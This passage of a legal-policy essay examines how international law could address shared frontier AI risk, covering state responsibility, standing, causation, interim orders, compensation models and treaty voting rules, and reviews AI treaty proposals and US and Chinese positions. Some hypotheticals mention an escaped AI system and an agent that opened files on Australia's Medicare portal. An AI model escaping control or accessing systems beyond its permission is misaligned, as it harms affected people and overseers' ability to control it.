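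A state with a strong case can still fail for lack of jurisdiction. After Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States each brought proceedings at the International Court of Justice. The Court held that it lacked jurisdiction over Israel's claim, and the other two governments withdrew theirs.

State B could avoid the problem by asking for an advisory opinion, which has no defendant. According to Courtoy's *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague*, the request for the climate opinion began with law students at the University of the South Pacific, who persuaded the government of Vanuatu. Vanuatu put the draft resolution forward with a core group of 18 states. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2023, with 132 states as co-sponsors. Almost 28 months later, the Court stated the law in general terms and did not decide whether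 any particular state had broken it.

A similar request about AI could settle whether the duty of prevention covers shared AI risk. That would help every later claimant, but it would not produce an order against State A.

### Which states may claim

The general rules on claims are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which cover the consequences of breaking any rule of international law. Any government may protest against a breach, but to make a formal claim, a state must qualify under Article 42, as an injured state, or under Article 48, as a state acting in a collective interest.

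| Basis | Who qualifies | Example from AI | What the state can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 42(a) | A state to which the other owed the duty individually | State A refuses to answer State B's justified request for notice | All remedies, for itself |
| Article 42(b)(i) | A state that a breach of a collective duty specially affects | An escaped system spreads everywhere but destroys only State B's power grid | All remedies, for itself |
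| Article 42(b)(ii) | Every state bound by a duty that each performs only if the others do | State A secretly breaks a joint pause on training | All remedies, for itself |
| Article 48 | Any state, if the duty is owed to the international community | State A endangers State B, and State C objects | An end to the breach, guarantees against repetition, and reparation for the victims |

A worldwide disaster fits the second row badly. The ILC's example is pollution of the high seas that reaches the beaches of a few countries. Those countries count as injured because the breach affects them in a way that "distinguishes" them from other states. If an AI disaster ruined all 192 other states equally, none would be specially affected on this test.

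Article 42(a) avoids this odd result if State A owes its duty of prevention to each state separately. The International Law Commission accepts that general international law can create individual duties between particular states, such as two that share a river. The Prevention Articles support the same reading for AI, because they require State A to notify and consult each government at risk. Under Article 46, each of the 192 other states could then bring its own claim, as long as they coordinated to avoid collecting twice for the same loss.

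Article 42(b)(ii) would become important if states agreed to limit AI training. The ILC's examples of what it covers are disarmament treaties and nuclear-free zones, where each party's restraint depends on everyone else's. Every party can react to a breach of such a treaty, even if it has suffered no measurable damage.

### Obligations owed to everyone

Article 48 rests on the ICJ's 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction*, which held that some obligations, known as erga omnes ("towards all"), are the concern of all states. The Court's examples were the bans on aggression and genocide, and the basic rights of the person. The ILC declined to draw up a full list because it expected the category to change.

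The International Court of Justice extended the category in its climate opinion. It reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas", so the duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases are owed to all, in particular the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm.

The Court made that last point about greenhouse gases, and its reason was a shared interest in something no state owns, so State C would do better to argue by analogy than to quote it in a complaint about AI. If all states have a common interest in an atmosphere that supports human life, they presumably also have one in avoiding a disaster that could end human life. No court has accepted this argument for AI.

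A second argument relies on the basic rights of the person, which were already on the 1970 list. If State A let a laboratory endanger its own population, other states might bring a claim on behalf of those people, whose protection the Prevention Articles leave to their own government. The claimant states would have to show that poor regulation of AI violates the right to life.

Article 48 adds less for a shared AI risk than for the high seas, because a worldwide danger puts every state at risk, and each may be able to claim under Article 42. Article 48 matters more for smaller harms. After the Medicare breach, for example, New Zealand could have demanded guarantees from the United States on Australia's behalf, but only if the United States had broken a duty owed to all.

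A state that claims under Article 48 cannot collect compensation for itself. In a 1923 case about Germany's refusal to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal, Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and sought only a declaration. France, whose national had borne the loss, received damages.

### Several states at fault

Suppose a developer in State A built the harmful model using a data centre in State D, and neither government supervised the work. If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets a victim invoke the responsibility of each. Here, State A and State D would have committed separate wrongful acts that contributed to the same damage, so, according to the International Law Commission, each would be responsible for its own conduct.

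State D could not excuse itself by pointing to State A. The ILC illustrates this with the *Corfu Channel* case, in which Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines that damaged British ships. Albania was still responsible for failing to warn the ships, and nobody suggested that Yugoslavia's role reduced Albania's responsibility.

A victim can also sue one state without the others. Australia had administered Nauru on behalf of itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and Nauru later brought a claim against Australia alone over phosphate mining there. The ICJ rejected Australia's argument that the other two had to be parties, but did not decide whether Australia would owe all of the damages or only a share. In a settlement, Australia agreed to pay the full amount of the claim in instalments, and the other two governments contributed.

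In an AI case, acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction could decide which state ends up in court. If State D accepts it and State A does not, State B can sue State D for failing to supervise its data centre, even though State A may have been more at fault.

States can agree in advance how to divide compensation. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, if two countries' satellites collide and harm a third country, it can claim the whole amount from either. The two launching countries then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. Suppose an AI accident caused State B 1,000 in damage, and State A was 70% at fault and State D 30%. Under a similar rule, State B could collect the full 1,000 from State D, which could then recover 700 from State A. General international law does not clearly give State B the right to collect the full amount from State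 D.

### Causation when there are many contributors

If State B wants compensation, it also has to prove causation. In the climate proceedings, the International Court of Justice said that a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury, and it thought this test flexible enough for climate change. The Court rejected the views of some governments that causation was impossible to establish for such a diffuse problem, and of others that it should be presumed.

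The Court said a claimant must first link a particular event or trend, such as a drought, to climate change, and then show how much of the damage is due to a particular state. Scientists can often do the first. For the second step, the Court noted that scientists can calculate each country's total emissions, past and present. It accepted that the link between a state and the damage is weaker than for local pollution, and left the rest to be decided case by case.

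The second step does not transfer easily to AI. Each ton of carbon dioxide adds to the same warming, so a country's share of emissions is at least a starting point for its share of the harm. If five states each have a laboratory with a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, each laboratory makes a disaster more likely. But if State A's laboratory then causes one, the other four states have contributed to the danger but probably not to the damage. State B might argue that the other four states' haste led State A to cut its own tests short. That would be hard to prove, and nobody records competitive pressure as countries record emissions.

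Another difficulty arises when the source is unknown. If investigators found that terrorists had used one of three published models to make a pathogen but could not tell which, State B would have trouble proving causation against any of the three states that had allowed publication. The Court's refusal to presume causation would make State B's claim harder to prove.

Neither difficulty affects whether a state is in breach. If all five states failed to regulate their laboratories, State B could demand that each of them start doing so, without showing which one would have caused the disaster. When a risk has several sources, a claim to end the breach is therefore more suitable than a claim for money.

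### Stopping the run

A state that is breaking international law must stop, and the International Court of Justice specified that this may require revoking the administrative or legislative measures that constitute the breach. For State A, that could mean withdrawing the permit. The Court also gave the example of a competent court ordering a government with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a proper one. By analogy, a court could order State A to carry out the assessment it skipped.

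An order to stop only works while the breach continues. If the company has already published the model's parameters, State A can stop it from publishing the next set but cannot recover the first. A final judgment usually takes years, so State B would need an interim order, which the ICJ calls provisional measures. The Court can grant one if it appears to have jurisdiction and there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

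The closest precedents are the cases that Australia and New Zealand brought against France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. About six weeks later, the Court told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries' territory. France, which denied that the Court had jurisdiction, tested again that year and the next. It then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and in December 1974 the Court held that there was nothing left to decide.

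Six weeks would be fast enough to interrupt a training run that lasts several months. But fallout from an atmospheric test is certain, while the chance of harm from State A's run might be one in a thousand. The harm would be irreparable, but it is unclear whether such a chance is "real and imminent". State B would also have to explain why this run is dangerous, with little access to the evidence. Since 2001 the Court has held that its interim orders are binding, though a government could still ignore them.

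Without a court, State B might turn to countermeasures. These are steps, such as suspending a trade concession, that would normally break its obligations to State A but are lawful as a response to State A's breach. The International Law Commission requires them to be proportionate, peaceful and temporary. State B must first demand that State A comply, and offer to negotiate.

State B may use countermeasures only if State A has broken the law. If State A assessed the risk, consulted everyone and then went ahead as Article 9(3) allows, there may be no breach. If State B wrongly judges State A to be in breach and takes countermeasures, State B becomes responsible for its own violation. It could still take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as withdrawing voluntary aid, or barring the company's products if no trade agreement protects them.

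Countermeasures also depend on leverage. The ILC warned that inequality between states makes them easier to abuse. It also makes them less useful to weak states. States with large markets could put pressure on the United States or China, but most of the 192 states could not.

### Paying for the damage

For a limited accident, the usual remedies are adequate. If an escaped agent disabled State B's hospitals and State A had been careless, State A could pay to rebuild the computer systems and compensate for other losses. The International Court of Justice can, exceptionally, award an estimated sum when the exact damage is uncertain.

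Courtoy criticises the climate opinion's formalistic treatment of climate justice. The Court held that the rules on responsibility apply equally to any injured state, however vulnerable. Courtoy notes that the Court considered vulnerability when describing what states must do for one another, but not when describing what a victim can claim. A poor country whose hospitals had weak computer security would likewise have to meet the same standard of proof as a rich one.

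If State A had taken proper care, State B would have no claim for breach. The ILC's 2006 principles on allocating loss are meant to help victims in that case, without affecting claims for breach. Tran looks to fields that already deal with large or uncertain harms for other ways to compensate victims.

| Model | How it works | Possible use for AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injury schemes | An international programme pays people without proof of fault | Injuries to individuals in countries with weak courts | Taxpayers might cover losses while companies keep the profits |
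| International Monetary Fund | Governments pool resources for a rapid response to a financial crisis | Emergency help after an attack on infrastructure | Governments may put their own interests first |
| Nuclear liability treaties | The plant's operator pays first, then its state, then a group of states | Large accidents at a known developer | Fixed ceilings, and disputes over who counts as the operator |

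During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine injury compensation schemes run with international bodies reached people in conflict zones, where a lawsuit would have been hopeless. A similar scheme for AI would spare patients having to prove why a chatbot gave them dangerous advice. Tran doubts that governments should fund it in full, because companies drive AI development and the public benefits of AI are less clear than those of vaccination. Public funding would be easier to justify where a government developed or deployed the system.

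Nuclear law is the most developed model. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, as later amended, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims bring all claims against it. The operator's insurance must cover at least €700 million, its state adds at least €500 million, and the participating states together add at least €300 million. Claims for property damage generally expire after ten years. Under the newer rules, claims for personal injury expire after thirty.

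Tran thinks finding one responsible operator for AI is close to infeasible, because many firms adapt and resell the same model, and small companies could not carry the liability. This objection is strong for a chatbot built on an open-weight model but much weaker for an accident during frontier training. In the Medicare case, one large company had built the model, chosen the task and run the agent.

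Even if the operator were known, there might not be enough money to compensate every state. If an AI accident cost each of the 193 UN members €1 billion, the three layers of the Paris scheme would cover less than 1% of the €193 billion total. Larger ceilings would help only up to a point, because such a scheme depends on unharmed states paying harmed ones, and a worldwide disaster might leave no state unharmed.

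## What kind of agreement could decide for all states at once?

Under Article 9(3) of the Prevention Articles, State A can start its training run even though forty governments object. Treaties on ocean life, hazardous waste, Antarctic mining and the ozone layer handle such disagreements in four different ways, ranging from letting one state decide alone to binding every member by a vote. People who want a treaty on frontier AI have to choose among similar rules.

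### Four treaties, four rules

The High Seas Treaty, an agreement on marine life outside national waters, comes closest to Article 9(3). States adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026. Suppose a company wants to anchor a large fish farm in the open ocean. The state with jurisdiction or control over the project must assess its effects if there are reasonable grounds to expect serious harm, and must publish the report. Under Article 34 of the treaty, that state also decides whether the project may proceed. It may approve the farm only if it concludes that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm to the marine environment.

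If the state decides at the outset that the farm needs no assessment, any other party has 40 days to register its views. The treaty's scientific body can then make recommendations, which the state must consider but need not follow. An objector gets more publicity and expert help than under the Prevention Articles, but still cannot stop the project.

The *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989) gives the objector much more power. The exporting state must notify the state that will receive the waste and every state it will cross. According to a summary by SPREP, an environmental organization of Pacific island governments, the shipment may leave only once all of them have consented in writing. A state may also ban imports altogether, and the other parties must then block waste exports to it. But State B can only keep waste out of its own territory,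 so the exporter can look for another state that will take it.

The Basel consent rule works because a shipment has a destination where officials can turn it back. The agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal passed through no such checkpoint. Requiring consent would be reasonable for selling an AI service in State B, because State B can license the service or keep it off the market. Under the same rule, a training run that endangers the whole world would need the consent of all 192 other states.

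Article 3 of the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, concluded in Wellington in June 1988, prohibited all mining activity except under the convention's own procedure. A company could look for minerals without permission from the convention's institutions, but its government had to give nine months' notice and supply an impact assessment. Exploratory drilling could not begin until a commission opened the area, and Article 41(2) required a consensus of the commission's members.

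Article 22 defined consensus as the absence of a formal objection. If the chairman learned that a member would object, he had to consult the members and then bring together those most directly interested to look for a compromise. If they found none, the area stayed closed. The commission made most other substantive decisions by a three-quarters majority.

The Antarctic minerals convention also set a stricter test than the Prevention Articles. Under Article 10 of the Articles, benefits to State A can outweigh the danger to others. Article 4 of the convention allowed no activity until it was judged, among other things, that the activity would not significantly affect the global or regional climate, that technology existed to operate safely, and that there was capacity to respond to accidents. The judgment also had to take account of other mining activities. A similar test for State A's run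 would require judging whether anyone knows how to keep such a system under control, and would count the danger from rival laboratories.

Only members of the commission could vote on opening an area. They were the states that already had decision-making status under the Antarctic Treaty, states doing substantial relevant research there, and states sponsoring mining. All parties could attend a special meeting beforehand, and the commission had to give "special weight" to the meeting's conclusions.

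The convention never entered into force. Article 62 required ratification by 16 of the states that had negotiated it, including all those needed to set up its institutions for every part of Antarctica, which in effect meant all seven states with territorial claims. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* lists 19 signatories, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, but not Australia or France, which both have claims. Their refusal was enough to stop the treaty. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states adopted a protocol that bans mining.

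This failure was fortunate because nobody was mining in Antarctica yet, so a ban did not shut down any country's existing industry. If talks on an AI treaty failed in the same way, laboratories would continue training AI models.

The fourth rule is in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without every government having to ratify the change. Article 2(9) sets out the procedure:

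1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they cannot, they vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive notice of it.

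The parties used this procedure to adjust the limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. By 1996 the limits on the main group of chlorofluorocarbons had reached zero, except for essential uses and some production for developing countries. To control a new substance, however, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, according to the earlier text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The biggest consumers could therefore block a decision together, however many small countries wanted it. A later amendment, also published by UNEP, replaced this condition with the majorities in the two groups of countries.

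The table compares these rules with Article 9(3).

| Rule | Who decides | What an objector can do | Effect of silence | Can one state go ahead alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention Articles, Article 9(3) | The state of origin | Consult, then protest | Can delay the decision by up to six months | Yes |
| High Seas Treaty, 2023 | The state with jurisdiction or control | Register its views | None | Yes, after any assessment the treaty requires |
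| Basel Convention, 1989 | The exporting state and each state that receives the waste or lets it cross | Refuse the shipment | Normally stops the shipment | No |
| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 (never in force) | All members of the commission | Keep the area closed | Counts as agreement | No |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The parties, by qualified majority if consensus fails | Vote against, then comply or withdraw | The vote proceeds without that state | Not beyond the common limits |

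### Obstruction, unilateral action and outsiders

Suppose all 193 UN members had joined a treaty on frontier training. Under the High Seas rule, State A could start its run over the forty objections. Under the Basel or Antarctic rule, a single objection would stop it. The ILC refused to give states a veto because of this danger of obstruction. If the run needed two-thirds of the votes and every state voted, 129 states would have to approve. The forty objectors could not block the run, because that would take 65.

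The effect of a voting rule also depends on what happens if a vote fails. Under the Antarctic convention, areas stayed closed until the commission opened them, so an objector could stop another country's project. Under the Montreal Protocol, existing limits stay in place until the parties tighten them, so opponents of a proposal can protect their own producers. An AI treaty that required unanimity for each training run would let State A's rivals block its runs, while one that required unanimity for each new limit would let State A block every limit on its own laboratories.

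Requiring a majority in each of two groups would have a similar problem. Suppose one group were the states able to train frontier models and the other were all the remaining states. If the first group had five members, three would be a majority. If it had only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each could veto every decision.

The Montreal procedure solves one problem with notification by counting only parties present and voting, so a government with nobody to read the documents cannot hold up the rest. It still takes at least a year to get from a proposal to a binding limit, unless the parties choose an earlier date. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the leading AI model would change about seven times in that year.

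Common limits would also help with risks that add up. Under the Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that officials can weigh, one party can transfer part of its production allowance to another as long as their combined production stays within the limits. States with frontier laboratories could divide an agreed total risk among themselves and trade shares in the same way only if they could measure each laboratory's risk, and nobody can do that precisely enough. These states could instead limit the computation used in training, which is easier to measure but only a rough guide to danger.

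A treaty can use different rules for different decisions. States could set a ceiling by qualified majority, leave training runs below it to national regulators, and require a second vote for any run above it. An optimistic government could then decide alone only where a mistake would do limited damage. One hostile government could not block every run above the ceiling, as long as neither vote had to be unanimous.

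None of this binds a state that stays out. The Basel Convention generally forbids its parties from trading waste with non-parties, and the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals it controls. Such measures work if outsiders need something the members have. The Antarctic convention had less leverage because its commission could only draw an outsider's attention to activities that undermined the treaty's aims. Members can also leave. A party to the Antarctic convention could have withdrawn on two years' notice, and a state that lost an important vote on AI might also withdraw.

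### What the AI proposals choose

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has written one of the most detailed drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it can be done safely. The team thinks that building it sooner could well lead to human extinction, and estimates that solving the technical problems could take decades.

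Their limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition's authorities must approve and monitor it;
- below 10²², no approval is necessary.

The upper limit is one hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which several existing national rules begin to apply. It is also slightly below the training scale of some models that were already public in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones at that scale.

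An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. It could admit other powerful states later, and the coalition would try to recruit as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say over changes so that the agreement can respond quickly. With two members, neither can outvote the other, so the rule resembles the Antarctic consensus and would stop either country from going ahead alone. But the other 191 states would also be exposed if the council raised the limits too soon, and most of them would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues warned that a vote limited to those able to act may favour going ahead.

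The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level at which monitoring begins. A limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, because developers could reach dangerous capabilities with smaller and smaller training runs.

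The team expects countries outside the coalition to face export controls on AI chips, then sanctions, and possibly action to disrupt their projects. These measures would put pressure on outsiders without legally binding them. The team thinks this pressure is necessary because an American pause without China might gain only about six months, and a pause by both without global enforcement might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

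Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race would be worse. A government that puts the risk of extinction well below their 10% benchmark might not accept them. They say the political will for the treaty does not exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

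Moratoriums have been proposed before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for its draft of a global halt to dangerous AI development. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay, argues that testing models before release and controlling exports fall far short, because no available method would keep people in control of AI vastly more capable than they are. A ban would only postpone the question of who decides, because someone would eventually have to judge whether the conditions for lifting it had been met. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that task would presumably fall to the Executive Council.

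Other proposals leave decisions with national regulators. In 2023 researchers led by Robert Trager proposed an international organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. A country would qualify by meeting common standards for supervising AI. Members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and restrict those countries' supply of specialized chips. State A's regulator would still decide whether to allow the training run, and the organization would check whether State A's system for supervising AI met the standards.

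Certification would deal well with careless governments. In the Medicare case, a common standard could have required the United States to make developers report breaches promptly. Certification would do less about a careful government that misjudges a particular run, because that government would keep its certificate and the power to go ahead. It would influence states outside the agreement through trade, as the Basel Convention and the Montreal Protocol do.

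Political leaders outside the two main AI powers have made a less detailed proposal. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, describes "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched during the UN General Assembly in September. Its initial signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. The signatories want companies to publish safety protocols backed by mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also want the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds.

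These proposals do not give the UN body power to forbid a model. The states it convened could discuss a dangerous system but not stop it, which is closer to the Antarctic special meeting than to the Antarctic commission. The national government would keep the final decision but would have to explain itself to other governments.

### What governments say

The United States rejects a binding international limit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but acknowledged it had bad elements that people had to manage carefully. His main objection to international rules is that they could hold the United States back in its race with China.

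His AI adviser David Sacks claims more specifically, in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), that China has "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise to do so. The first claim comes from a rival government, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. The claim about verification needs a more careful answer.

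Scher and colleagues propose an agreement based on controlling chips. Training frontier AI models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could trace the chips, move them into monitored facilities and send inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in such a facility. The two governments could also use their intelligence agencies to check on each other independently.

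This is a plausible way to detect a large secret training run, but it requires both governments to accept intrusive inspections. Research is harder to monitor. The team suggests using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. It also says secret state projects could cause its agreement to fail. Sacks is therefore right that trust is scarce, but it doesn't follow that verification is impossible.

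China has used more cooperative language without accepting a limit. According to The Tribune, Xi Jinping said that both countries have the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. In these remarks, neither man said who would decide on a dangerous project, or whether China would obey a decision it opposed. The Tribune article argues that Beijing has taken the high ground in its rhetoric but conceded nothing on capability.

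China also has commercial reasons to be cautious. The Associated Press reports that China wants its cheaper open-source models widely adopted around the world, and that it has accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Beijing could see a training limit as a way to preserve the American lead. Scher and colleagues would answer that their limits apply to both countries and would end that lead, which is what Washington fears.

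Both governments agreed at their September summit to a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither arrangement gives anyone a vote on a training run. Neither country signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Not all American politicians support the president. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling on lawmakers to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

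The governments behind the Call, which include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, could start without the two leading powers, the United States and China. They would have to decide whether their treaty needed American and Chinese ratification to take effect. If it did, either country could block it, as Australia and France did with the Antarctic convention. Without that requirement, the treaty could take effect sooner but would at first cover only a small part of frontier development. Its members could refuse to buy models from companies that ignored the common standards. That would put pressure on developers that sell in their markets, but the members' own firms would lose access to some of the best models.
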